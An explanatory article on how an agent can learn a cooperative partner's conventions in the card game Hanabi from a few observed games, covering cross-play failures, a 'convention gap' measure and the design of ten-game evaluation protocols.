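# Learning a partner's conventions from a few observed games before playing

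## What does it mean to learn a partner's conventions by watching?

Learning a partner's conventions by watching is a problem in cooperative artificial intelligence. An agent receives records of a few games played by a team it has never met, then replaces one of the players and has to do well in the very next game. Skill alone is not enough, because the team has conventions, which are habits that nobody could deduce from the rules. For instance, one team may use a signal to mean "play this card", while an equally strong team uses the same signal to mean "hold on to this card". The problem is whether an outsider can learn such conventions from a handful of recorded games.

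The question grew out of research on robot soccer, where *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (Bowling and McCracken, 2005) studied a single agent joining an unknown team. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) made this a general challenge for the field. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a card game and proposed showing the agent ten of the team's games before it plays.

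### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards (four in games of four or five players) facing outwards, so everyone can see a player's hand except that player.

On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight shared hint tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. The teammate also learns that the remaining cards don't match. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card is the next one its stack needs, it is added to the stack. Otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

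The score is one point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. If the players lose their third life, the score is zero, however many cards they have stacked. This rule matters a great deal with unfamiliar partners, who misread each other and play wrong cards. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) scored 2,040 games between people and computer partners with and without this rule. The average was 7.2 with it and 12.1 without it. Only some Hanabi researchers apply the rule, so scores from different papers often aren't comparable.

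Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, and fewer with more players. The team wants to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank, and 29 hints are too few to identify all of them outright. Good teams therefore have to convey more with a hint than its literal content.

### What one hint carries

In an example position from Bard and colleagues, three of the four players matter, here named Anna, Ben and Clara. It is Anna's turn. Ben's only red card is the red 1, which the team needs. He also holds a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack has already passed it. Clara holds a playable blue 1. Anna points to Ben's red card and tells him it is red.

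Taken literally, the hint tells Ben only that the card is red, so it could still have any rank. But Anna spent a scarce token on it and passed over Clara's blue 1 to do so. She had little reason to mention the red card unless Ben could use it, so he infers that it is playable and plays it. Anna also named the colour when she could have told him about his 1s, so perhaps another of his cards is a 1 that can't be played.

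Experienced players go further with a move they call the finesse. Suppose Anna had told Clara about a 2 in Clara's hand. The card is the red 2, but only the white stack is ready for a 2, so Clara will probably mistake it for the white 2 and play it. Ben, who moves before Clara, can see that the hint would lead her into this error. He can reasonably infer that he holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and that Anna expects him to play it first. Anna then gets two cards played with one hint token, including a card her hint didn't mention.

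To measure how much this sort of reading adds to the literal hints, Fukushima and colleagues computed, for every card a player put down, the exact probability that it would fail given only those hints and the cards in view. In one of their examples, hints have established that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue at 3, so a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Eight copies that the player can't see match the hints, and three of them are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s), so the literal probability of failure is 5/8.

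The convention gap is the average of these predicted failure probabilities minus the share of plays that failed. Across 9,017 plays by people paired with people, the prediction was 31.4% and the actual rate was 5.3%. The gap also depends on the partner. When people played with one of three computer partners, the literal prediction was roughly 38 to 41% for all three. Yet people's plays failed 34.4% of the time with a program that gives informative hints without reasoning about intent, and 14.4% of the time with one that chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the human. The difference held among participants who had played with both programs.

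I would not attribute the whole gap to convention, and the measure's inventors don't either. A partner who simply likes to hint at playable cards also produces a gap. The human pairs also came from a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so they are probably near the top of the range.

### Reading intent and learning a convention

Ben can infer the intent behind a single hint, meaning the fact about the cards that made Anna choose it, if he knows how she uses hints. The agent with the game records has a harder task because it doesn't yet know how the team uses hints. It has to infer the convention itself, and it needs to see many actions to do that.

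Bard and colleagues noticed that complete beginners at Hanabi signal playable cards, and trust such signals, in their first game. They seem to need only the assumption that everyone is trying to help. But there is usually more than one way to help. FireFlower, a hand-written Hanabi program with human-style rules, generally uses a hint to mean "play this". When the hint lands on the card its partner would otherwise discard next, it often means "keep this". Both messages are useful, so a stranger needs to know a team's convention to tell which one it is sending.

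An agent that infers a partner's intent using the wrong convention can be worse informed than one that takes hints literally. SmartBot, another hand-written program, tracks what each player should know by assuming that everyone follows SmartBot's own rules. When its partners follow other rules, it can wrongly rule out every possible identity for one of its cards.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two inferences depend on each other. Suppose a card has a 50% chance of being playable before the hint. A "play" team gives the hint with probability 0.6 when the card is playable and 0.1 when it isn't, and a "keep" team does the reverse. By Bayes' rule, a player who knows the partner is from a "play" team should put the probability that the card is playable at 6/7, or about 86%. For a partner known to be from a "keep" team, the probability is about 14%. A newcomer who thinks both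 kinds of team are equally likely should still put it at 50%.

Now let the newcomer watch. In a record that shows the cards, it sees the team hint at a card that was in fact playable. A "play" team was six times as likely to do that, so the odds move from 1:1 to 6:1, and a second such hint makes them 36:1. When the newcomer then takes its seat and receives a hint of its own, it can put the chance that its card is playable at about 84%, nearly as high as for a player who knew the convention all along. In general, the weight on each candidate convention is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gives to every recorded action:

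P(convention | records) ∝ P(convention) × ∏ P(action | what the player had seen, convention)

The watcher also has to guess the intent behind particular actions to use them as evidence about the convention. Many recorded hints fit both conventions, because the card was playable and also worth keeping. To tell what the hinter intended, the watcher can check whether the hinter passed over a more urgent warning elsewhere and whether the teammate played the card at once. I suspect most of the difficulty in practice lies in guessing intent, because a real watcher may not have a list of candidate conventions like the two in the calculation above.

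### Policies, self-play and cross-play

A policy, or strategy, is a complete rule for what an agent does after any history it may have seen. The players' policies together make up the team's joint policy. A convention is the part of a joint policy that gives an action a meaning the other players must know, when another choice would have worked equally well. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who defined a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. An agent that has learned to play by trial and error need not contain a list of conventions. The word describes a regularity in the agent's behavior, so someone who can only watch the agent can still look for its conventions.

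In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. Bob sees only a lamp, which Alice can switch on or leave off. He gains 10 points for guessing the animal correctly and loses 10 for guessing wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, and either player can quit for a small reward. The conventions "on means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, settled on "on means cat", while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on means dog" to be the natural convention.

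Self-play training means training an agent by having it play with copies of itself. Cross-play pairs agents that did not train together. Write J(A₁, B₂) for the average score when agent A sits in the first seat and agent B in the second. A's self-play score is J(A₁, A₂). For two players, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score by averaging over both seatings:

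XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Two lamp players who always signal but hold opposite conventions each score 10 in self-play and minus 10 in cross-play. Something similar happens in Hanabi. Jeon and Kim (2023) found in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* that agents trained with identical settings can still learn different strategies.

The best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner. In the lamp game, that means adopting the partner's convention. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both lamp conventions are equilibria, so finding one of them doesn't show which one a given partner uses. One recorded round is enough to tell, provided the record shows the animal and the partner is consistent. Hanabi has far more signals, and their meaning depends on the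 state of the game, so it matters much more how many games are observed.

Bard and colleagues use "self-play" in two senses, which causes confusion. They use it for the training method, but they also recommend giving the agent "self-play games" of its future teammates, which are recordings of the partner's own team playing together. The agent takes no part in these games, and the team may never have trained at all, since a hand-written program can produce them too. "Observed games" is a clearer name for them.

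### Where watching fits among the neighbouring problems

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Stone and colleagues proposed a test very close to the opening scene, in which the tester draws a competent team from a pool, replaces a random member with the newcomer and records the score. They wrote that if the teammate's strategy is fixed, the newcomer should learn it and play the best response. Watching old games is allowed. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) rule out joint training and agreed roles, but they allow the newcomer to arrive with some knowledge of its teammates.

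Zero-shot coordination allows an agent less information about its partner but lets it assume more about how that partner was trained. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) imagine designers who agree on a learning method, train their agents separately and pair them once. Neither agent gets any data on how the other behaves, but each can assume that the other was built for such a pairing. An agent that has studied its partner's games is therefore outside this setting, even if it has never played with that partner. Researchers use the term loosely, though, and Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork.

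Few-shot coordination means adapting to a new partner from a small number of games. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the agent plays these games itself, and the paper measures how far its score falls short of the best response, summed over the period of adaptation. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to recorded games. Developers get a limited set of human games, and their agents then play with partners trained to imitate people. Unlike an agent that plays, one that only watches can't try out a hint to see how its partner reacts, and it sees only the situations the recorded team happened to meet.

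## Why are good cooperative strategies not unique?

In chess and two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who has found an equilibrium of such a zero-sum game can safely play a stranger without first studying the stranger's habits. This is not true of cooperative games, where two teams that each have an excellent strategy can both play badly after exchanging one player.

A short chain of inequalities shows where the difference comes from. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. In a zero-sum game, the second player gets minus u. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, so that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Then:

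u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y)

The first step holds because the second player wants u low and can't lower it by moving from y to y′. The next holds because the first player wants u high and can't raise it by moving from x′ to x. The same two arguments give the remaining steps. Since the chain starts and ends with the same number, all four pairings are worth the same. Equilibria of these games are therefore interchangeable, and as Bard and colleagues point out, finding any one of them gives a player a worst-case guarantee.

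In a cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff u. The equilibrium conditions then imply only that u(x, y′) is at most u(x, y) and at most u(x′, y′). The mixed pair can at best match the weaker of the two teams, and it can do far worse.

### A code with 120 versions

In a simplified version of Hanabi, one player sees which of a teammate's five cards is playable and may name one of five colours, even one the teammate doesn't hold. The teammate then plays a card. Before the game, the team agrees on a code in which each colour stands for a different position in the hand. The first colour can stand for any of five positions, the second for any of the remaining four, and so on, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible codes, all of which work perfectly.

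If two teams choose their codes independently and at random, they have the same code with probability 1/120. Of the 120 codes one team might have, 44 match the other team's code on no colours, 45 on one, 20 on two, 10 on three and one on all five. The average is exactly one colour out of five, so a newcomer who sticks to its old code will pick the right card 20% of the time, the same rate as random guessing.

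Partial agreement helps even less in Hanabi because the team has only three lives. If the hinter uses every colour once and the team loses a life for each misread hint, the team survives only when at least three colours match. This is true of 11 of the 120 codes, or about 9%.

A watcher can learn the convention quickly in this small game. Each recorded hint, together with the play that follows it, shows what one colour means. If the hinter uses the five colours equally often, the watcher will have seen four of them after about six and a half hints on average, and can work out the fifth by elimination.

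### Relabelled codes, different strategies and poor equilibria

The 120 codes are all the same strategy with the colours renamed. Real Hanabi has this symmetry too, because every colour has the same ten cards. Renaming the colours throughout a team's policy gives another policy with exactly the same average score. Ranks don't have this symmetry, because players must start each colour with a 1 and each colour has only one 5.

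Other strategies play differently but score about the same on average. In Bard and colleagues' two-player tests, the hand-written programs SmartBot and FireFlower averaged 22.99 and 22.56 points with copies of themselves, but FireFlower reached the perfect score in 52.6% of its games and SmartBot in 29.6%. FireFlower's creator aimed for perfect games more than for a high average.

HatBot, a program for five players, works differently from both. Each player holds four cards, and HatBot can recommend that a teammate play or discard any one of them, which makes eight possible recommendations, numbered from 0 to 7. A hint can go to any of four teammates and can name a colour or a rank, which also makes eight options. HatBot uses a fixed rule to choose a recommendation for each teammate, then adds the four numbers and divides by 8. The remainder determines which hint it gives.

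Suppose the numbers for the four teammates' recommendations are 2, 5, 1 and 7. They add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, and the hint conveys that remainder. The teammate whose number is 1 can see the other three hands and work out the 2, the 5 and the 7, which add up to 14. Only a 1 would bring the remainder to 7, so that player knows their own recommendation. All four teammates can do the same calculation, so a single hint advises everyone at once. HatBot averaged 22.56 points with five players, compared with 20.25 for SmartBot. Renaming colours cannot turn HatBot into SmartBot or FireFlower, and a player who interpreted a HatBot hint by those bots' human-style conventions would misunderstand it.

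Some equilibria are bad. In the colour game, suppose the hinter names colours at random and the teammate ignores them and plays a random card. They succeed one time in five. Using a code doesn't help the hinter if the teammate ignores it, and listening doesn't help the teammate if the colours are random. Neither player can improve the result by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium.

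Teams that do communicate can also get stuck. To swap the meanings of red and blue, both players have to change both entries in the code at the same time. Standard training methods explore by occasionally trying an unusual action. A player who tries a single unusual hint mostly learns that the partner misreads it, even if the new code would be better once both players had adopted it. Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player agents with identical settings, and roughly a third of them were below 15 points and had apparently stopped improving. These runs show that self-play training often ends at a mediocre strategy. They don't prove that the stalled teams are at an equilibrium, since a learning algorithm can also stall where one player could still gain by changing strategy alone.

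### What independently trained agents learned

These 50 agents learned through an actor-critic method, which raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Each agent's neural network has a memory of the game so far. Bard and colleagues took the ten best agents and had every pair play 1,000 games to see how well agents from separate training runs would cooperate.

The ten agents averaged between 20.7 and 22.8 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only about 1.0 when paired with one another. The best pair of different agents scored only 3.4, and two of the ten never averaged more than 0.2 with any other agent. In the four-player version, agents scored 17.8 to 20.6 in teams of their own copies and about 1.6 in mixed teams, where one agent joined three copies of another, though one mixed team reached 7.3.

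A team that loses all three lives scores zero, even if it had already stacked cards, so these averages exaggerate the collapse somewhat. But agents trained with the same method and settings still couldn't finish a game together.

To see what the agents had learned, Bard and colleagues tabulated how often each action followed every other action in two-player games. For two actor-critic agents, here called A and B, these were the most common responses to some of the hints. Position 5 holds the newest card.

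| Hint received | Agent A's most common response | Agent B's most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Discard card 4 (38%) | Play card 5 (97%) |
| Yellow | Discard card 4 (45%) | Play card 2 (94%) |
| Green | Discard card 4 (37%) | Play card 4 (99%) |
| White | Discard card 4 (44%) | Play card 4 (98%) |
| Blue | Discard card 4 (44%) | Play card 2 (95%) |
| Rank 1 | Play card 5 (64%) | Play card 3 (73%) |
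| Rank 4 | Play card 4 (55%) | Discard card 2 (32%) |
| Rank 5 | Play card 4 (55%) | Play card 5 (97%) |

Agent B's colour hints are close to the toy code. Two colours point to card 2 and two to card 4, perhaps because a real hint has to match a card in the partner's hand. If the partner has no green card, the player can hint white instead. Renaming the colours gives 30 different versions of this code, all equally good. Agent A, however, tends to discard card 4 whichever colour the hint names. If A joined B's team and gave a colour hint to mean "discard card 4", B would almost certainly play a card instead, and quite possibly lose a life.

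Both agents also seem to treat discards as signals. Agent B plays card 2 in 6% of its actions overall, but in 71% of cases after its partner discards card 4. Agent A plays card 4 in 10% of its actions overall, but in 42% of cases after its partner discards card 5. Another feature of the situation could explain part of these increases, but an observer who recorded only the hints would probably still miss some of what the partners communicate.

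A watcher could learn some of B's conventions from very few games. Yellow hints make up about 2% of the actions in B's games. If a game lasts around 60 turns, ten games contain roughly a dozen yellow hints, and the partner would play card 2 after nearly all of them. B's response to a rank 4 hint would take much longer to work out, because it varies with something not in the table.

### An exception that mostly held

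The second learning method that Bard and colleagues tested, Rainbow, estimates the future score of each possible action and usually picks the highest. Its agents were much more alike. In the tables for three of them, a hint of rank 1, 2 or 3 led the partner to play its newest card between 47% and 54% of the time. They gave colour hints a quarter to a third as often as the actor-critic agents did.

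Bard and colleagues offer two speculative explanations. Their Rainbow agents see the current state of the game and the last action but remember nothing earlier, so they have far fewer possible strategies. They also begin training with a lot of random play. Random Hanabi games nearly always end with a score of zero, which pushes the estimated value of every action towards zero. Separate runs may therefore start learning from nearly the same value estimates.

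A larger test suggests that this is unreliable. Jeon and Kim trained 11 Rainbow agents with identical settings. Most pairs averaged above 10 points, far better than the actor-critic agents but well short of the roughly 20 that each agent scored with itself. One agent scored 19.58 with itself and failed with all the others.

Jeon and Kim also took about 86,000 recorded situations and counted how often two agents would choose different actions in them. Among the Rainbow agents, this count had a correlation of −0.978 with the pair's score. The one odd agent, which is in 10 of the 55 pairs, may account for much of that correlation. When they paired Rainbow agents with six rule-based programs, the correlation was only −0.554. No such pair averaged as much as 8 points, so there was little variation in the scores to explain.

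The six rule-based programs did not have this problem when paired with each other. All 15 pairings scored about as well as the weaker program did with its own copy, or better. Flawed, a program that takes reckless risks, averaged 7.59 with itself and 10.00 with a more careful partner. By the inequalities above, two Flawed players aren't at an equilibrium, since one of them could gain by switching to the careful program.

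These programs share many rules, such as playing any card that is certain to fit. They play well with each other partly because they rely so little on private conventions. Even the best of them averaged only 16.74 when paired with itself, several points below the actor-critic agents that fail with unfamiliar partners.

### Scoring the diversity of a pool

A test of adaptation needs partners who really do play differently. For a pool of n agents, Nekoei and colleagues measure this with the diversity score D, where C<sub>ij</sub> is the average score of agents i and j together:

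D = 1 − (average of C<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs of different agents) / 25

Suppose two agents in a pool of three score 20 together, and each scores 2 with the third. The average over the three pairs is 8, so D = 1 − 8/25 = 0.68. If all three pairs scored 2, D would be 0.92. For the ten two-player actor-critic agents above, the average is about 1.0, so D is about 0.96.

A pool of agents that score nothing with any partner would also get a high D. Nekoei and colleagues therefore report the pool's strength as well, which is the average of the best score each agent can reach with a suitable partner, divided by 25. If we use self-play scores to approximate these best scores, the ten actor-critic agents have a strength of about 0.86, so the pool is both strong and diverse by these measures.

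A high D shows that strangers fail together, but not how much a newcomer would have to learn to play with them. In the toy code, for example, one could build a pool by taking agent B and renaming its colours in different ways. The copies would misread one another's colour hints, so D would probably be high even though the pool contained only one strategy. A newcomer that already knew this strategy would only have to learn each partner's colour names.

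### Measuring conventions without swapping partners

Cross-play scores reveal conventions only when they break down. The convention gap, predicted minus actual failures, can be measured from a team's ordinary games. For the exact calculation, Fukushima and colleagues list every combination of cards the player's whole hand could contain given the hints, weight each by the number of ways the unseen cards could produce it, and find the weighted share in which the played card would fail.

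Calculating card by card would leave out some of what the player knows. Suppose hints have shown that one card in the player's hand is a blue 2 and another is either a red 2 or a blue 2. If the player can see one of the two blue 2s elsewhere, the hand can hold only one. The combination with two blue 2s therefore gets zero weight, and the second card must be a red 2.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what the hints literally reveal. Every order of the deck that fits the record is then equally likely, so the literal probability of failure is the true one. In a simulation of about 2.06 million plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points. If the shuffle is fair and nobody has outside information,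 a gap that persists over many games means that the partner's choices carried information beyond what the hints literally reveal.

We can't tell which convention a team uses from the gap between its predicted and actual failure rates. In the colour game, a colour taken literally gives no clue to the position of the playable card, so the predicted failure rate is 80%. A team with a shared code never fails, so its gap is 80 points whichever of the 120 codes it uses. Randomly paired players from two such teams fail 80% of the time on average, so their average gap is zero.

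The main human corpus comes from hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi. Fukushima and colleagues downloaded its 1,500 most recent standard two-player games in February 2026 and removed unfinished games, games with known bots, and plays by suspected bot accounts. This left 425 games with 9,017 plays by 155 people. Leaving out unfinished games could have biased the result, since people tend to abandon games that are going badly. But the unfinished games had a gap of 28.5 points, slightly above the 26.2 for finished games.

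The human players failed 5.3% of the time. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, they would have failed 15.6% of the time. On average, the cards they chose looked riskier by the literal calculation but turned out to be safer.

Rule-based programs show almost the opposite. In 4,900 simulated games between seven such programs, including versions of the six that Jeon and Kim paired, the gap was −0.6 points. Nearly 82% of their plays were cards that literal information had already made certain. This fits how easily such programs play together. But a gap near zero doesn't prove that their partners' hints were uninformative, because a program that plays only cards already made certain has a gap of zero whatever its partner does.

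### Where people and trained agents put their meanings

Off-belief learning trains agents in levels. The first level learns to take past actions almost literally, and each later level learns to interpret the play of the level below it. Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap at five levels, using 1,000 self-play games for each. The gaps in this table are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
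|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

Higher levels play cards that look more dangerous, yet from level 2 onwards their plays fail only 2% to 3% of the time. People have the largest gap between how risky their plays look and how often they fail, but human pairs average 18.52 points a game, compared with 24.16 for level 5.

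Fukushima and Puphal asked which situations produce these gaps. The most common convention looks the same in people and agents. When a player plays a card immediately after a colour hint that touched it, the gap is 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. Across the situations that all the groups share, the average difference between human and agent results drops from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. On the conventions that people and agents share, level 5 isn't clearly closer to human play than level 2 is.

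People differ from the agents when a hint touches one card and the partner responds by playing another. After a colour hint to a different card, the gap is 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. These moves make up 2.64% of human plays and 0.28% of level 5's. The most striking examples are 193 plays of cards that no hint had touched. Based on literal information, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. One would expect this pattern from the finesse.

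The same pattern appears in a second collection of 1,858 human games, whose results across situations correlate with those of the first at 0.97. This is good evidence that the first set of games wasn't a fluke, but both collections come from hanab.live, so people elsewhere may play differently.

Fukushima and Puphal also tried removing conventions. When they stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents could still use the hint later, and they made many of the blocked plays then. Plays of cards hinted earlier rose from 34% of all plays to 66%, and the gap on those plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points.

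In another test, they blocked the eight types of play that contributed most to the gap. Blocking them one at a time lowered the score by a combined 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. Apparently, when one type of play is blocked, the agents can often convey the same information through another. The agents could not retrain, so a team that could adjust to the restrictions would probably lose fewer points. A single team can have several conventions that serve much the same purpose, and a newcomer who misses one may still get the message through another.

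### Why ten games are too few for these statistics

Fukushima and Puphal required 52 to 139 plays in a given type of situation, depending on the agents' level, to estimate the gap there to within about 5 percentage points. The human pairs made about 21 plays a game, so ten games contain about 212 plays across all types. Around 61 of these would come immediately after a colour hint about the played card, which is just enough for the lower requirement. Only five or six would follow a colour hint about a different card, so collecting 52 of those would take more than 90 games.

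A newcomer doesn't need to measure a convention this precisely to use it. If it already knows that some teams use the finesse, one clear example may be enough to make it suspect that this team does too, because a player who took hints literally would rarely risk playing an untouched card just after a partner hinted at a different one. A newcomer who had never heard of the finesse would have to notice the pattern in five or six plays scattered over ten games, and work out which card in the hand the hint was meant to get played.

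## What should the agent be allowed to see before it plays?

Bard and colleagues recommended letting an agent observe ten games before testing how well it joins an unfamiliar team. They also named two other arrangements, in which the agent plays ten warm-up games or gets no prior information. Each arrangement rewards a different skill, so an agent that does well under one may do badly under another.

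### The ten-game protocol

The tester starts with a held-out pool, a set of partners that the agent never met in training. The pool should contain diverse strategies, and its members can be hand-written programs or trained agents. Each trial with a partner from the pool has three steps:

1. The tester gives the agent ten random games that the partner's team played on its own.
2. The agent takes a random seat in that team and plays one game.
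3. The tester records the score and resets the agent, so that it remembers nothing in the next trial.

Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per team, using at least 100 different sets of ten games. The tester should report the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the same figures for the team playing without the newcomer. They also recommend a table showing how the pool's teams score when mixed with one another, to check the pool's diversity.

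Without the reset, the agent would soon have learned about its partner from far more than ten games. A hundred sets contain up to 1,000 different recorded games, and the agent would also remember every game it had played itself.

The tester needs many sets because some are more helpful than others. One set of ten games might contain several clear finesses and another none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's expected score varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that scores after the same set vary with a standard deviation of 6. The variance of the overall average is then:

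5² / (number of sets) + 6² / (number of trials)

Extra trials can't make up for too few sets. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 0.5 points for 100 sets, about 1.6 for ten, and 5 for one.

In games of three to five players, Bard and colleagues allow only two distinct agents. The newcomer takes one seat, and copies of a single partner fill the rest. If two different strangers joined the newcomer, they might misread each other and lower the newcomer's score. Two-player games don't have this problem, but the score can still depend on who starts. In *Meta-Learning Action Conventions in Ad-Hoc Hanabi*, Sarmasi (2021) paired neural copies of two rule-based programs, Outer and Piers. The pair averaged 4.1 points when one of them started and 7.2 when the other did.

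The recommendations should also include the same agent's score without the ten games, as a comparison. An agent that averages 15 points may have learned the team's conventions from the records, or it may play in a way that suits most partners. Low scores are hard to interpret too. Fukushima and Puphal point out that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where the players used it. A tester has to look at the moves to find out what the newcomer misunderstood.

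### Do the records reveal hidden cards?

Bard and colleagues don't say whether the ten records show every hand or only what one player could see. This affects how easily the agent can learn a convention, because a hint is much better evidence if the agent knows which card the hinter was looking at.

In a two-player game, a record made from one seat always shows the other player's hand. It shows the cards of the player in that seat only when they leave the hand and turn face up. If this player receives a hint about a card on turn 10 and plays that card on turn 12, a watcher can then go back to turn 10 knowing what the hinter saw. If the game lasts until the deck is empty, at most five cards stay hidden. The watcher can identify them by checking which of the 50 cards are missing, though their order in the hand may remain unknown.

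A record from one seat therefore loses fairly little, but only if the agent rereads earlier turns in light of later ones. An agent that reads each turn once, in order, would learn more from a record that shows all the cards.

Sarmasi's records contain the acting player's view, with that player's own hand hidden. That is enough for an agent that only has to copy the team, because the player who chose the action couldn't see those cards either. In a two-player game, the two players' views together reveal both hands, but Sarmasi's network processes one view at a time and can't combine them. Two researchers could both follow the ten-game protocol and still give their agents rather different information, so they should report which kind of record they used.

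### Watching, playing and meeting blind

One alternative to observed games is to let the agent play ten unscored warm-up games with its partner. Another is to give it no prior information and average its score over the first ten games. Bard and colleagues accept that these alternatives may be harder, but they prefer observed games because the agent then sees examples of proper coordination, which focuses the test on its "ability to recognize intent in other agents' behaviour". Earlier in the paper, though, they describe the challenge as learning to play with unknown partners after "only a few games of interaction". That fits warm-up games better, since an agent that only watches doesn't interact with anyone.

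The agent can learn from games the team has already played, so nobody has to play bad games with it while it learns. In a record of a two-player game, both players use the conventions the agent needs to learn, so every action is potentially useful.

But the newcomer never sees how its partner treats a stranger who makes a mistake. The test partners that Dizdarević and colleagues built from human games have fixed neural networks, but they can still react, because their next action depends on everything that has happened in the game. After an unexpected hint, such a partner can consider that the other player may be using a different convention. Such moments are probably rare in the team's own games.

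*Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical "timid" agent that never gives a hint until another player has given one. Two copies of it would never hint, so even a thousand observed games would contain no hints, and a newcomer might reasonably conclude that the team doesn't use them. If the newcomer could play a warm-up game, giving a single hint would be enough to show otherwise.

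That ability to probe is the main advantage of warm-up games. A newcomer that wants to know what a yellow hint means to its partner can give one and see which card the partner plays. If the team loses a life, the final result isn't affected. But choosing a good experiment is a different skill from interpreting what happens. An agent that scores badly after ten warm-up games may have misunderstood its partner's actions, or it may never have tried the hints that would have helped.

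Warm-up games also contain less evidence about the partner. In a two-player game, half of the actions are the newcomer's own. And players with different conventions are likely to lose three lives early, which ends the game before many situations come up.

The newcomer can also distort what it is trying to measure. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, built an agent that estimates its partner's type from two quantities:

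- how often the partner gives a hint when a token is available
- how much the partner knows about the colour and rank of the cards it plays

With the right estimate of its partner's type, the agent could do better than a single general strategy. In actual play, it couldn't estimate the type accurately, apparently because its own behaviour interfered with its partner's. This could happen with the second quantity because what the partner knows about its cards depends largely on the hints it has received, and in a two-player game the agent gives all of those hints.

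The newcomer has no influence on the games it observes, but it does influence its partner once it starts to play. The partner may know much less about its own cards than it did with its usual teammate, and may therefore act differently than it did in the observed games.

With no prior information, the agent has to rely on general reasoning. In the lamp game with the cat and the dog, strangers who rely on a signal win 10 points half the time and lose 10 the other half, for an average of zero. Alice does better by showing Bob the animal, which guarantees a score of 5. Different frontier language models scored well below 5 when Hayler and colleagues paired them in this game.

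So a blind first meeting is a useful test of whether an agent recognises that it has no shared convention and chooses a safe action. It can't test whether the agent would learn its partner's convention given the chance. In the lamp game, seeing one recorded round that reveals Bob's convention would raise Alice's score from 5 to 10.

### A toy comparison of the three tests

A made-up example shows how much the choice of test can change an agent's score. A partner uses one of two equally likely conventions, and a single game reveals which. The agent scores 1 if it uses the partner's convention and 0 otherwise.

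A newcomer that meets the partner blind has an expected score of 0.5 in the first game. If it watches one game beforehand, its expected score is 1. If it plays ten games with no prior information, it expects 0.5 in the first and 1 in each of the other nine, so its average is:

(0.5 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 0.95

The agent had only a 0.5 chance of success at the first meeting, which the average of 0.95 doesn't show. If the partner is a person who will play only once, or if one failure would have serious consequences, the 0.5 is the relevant number.

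With more conventions, the result depends heavily on what the newcomer learns from a failed game. The table covers the 120 possible codes from the simplified colour game and assumes that a game succeeds only if both players use exactly the same code. In the middle column, one game played together reveals the partner's whole code. In the last column, a failed game rules out only the code that the newcomer tried. An observed game reveals the whole code in both columns.

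| Test | Two conventions | 120 codes, one game reveals the code | 120 codes, a failure rules out one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game, no prior information | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Average of first ten games, no prior information | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.046 |
| One game after ten warm-up games | 1 | 1 | 0.092 |
| One game after watching | 1 | 1 | 1 |

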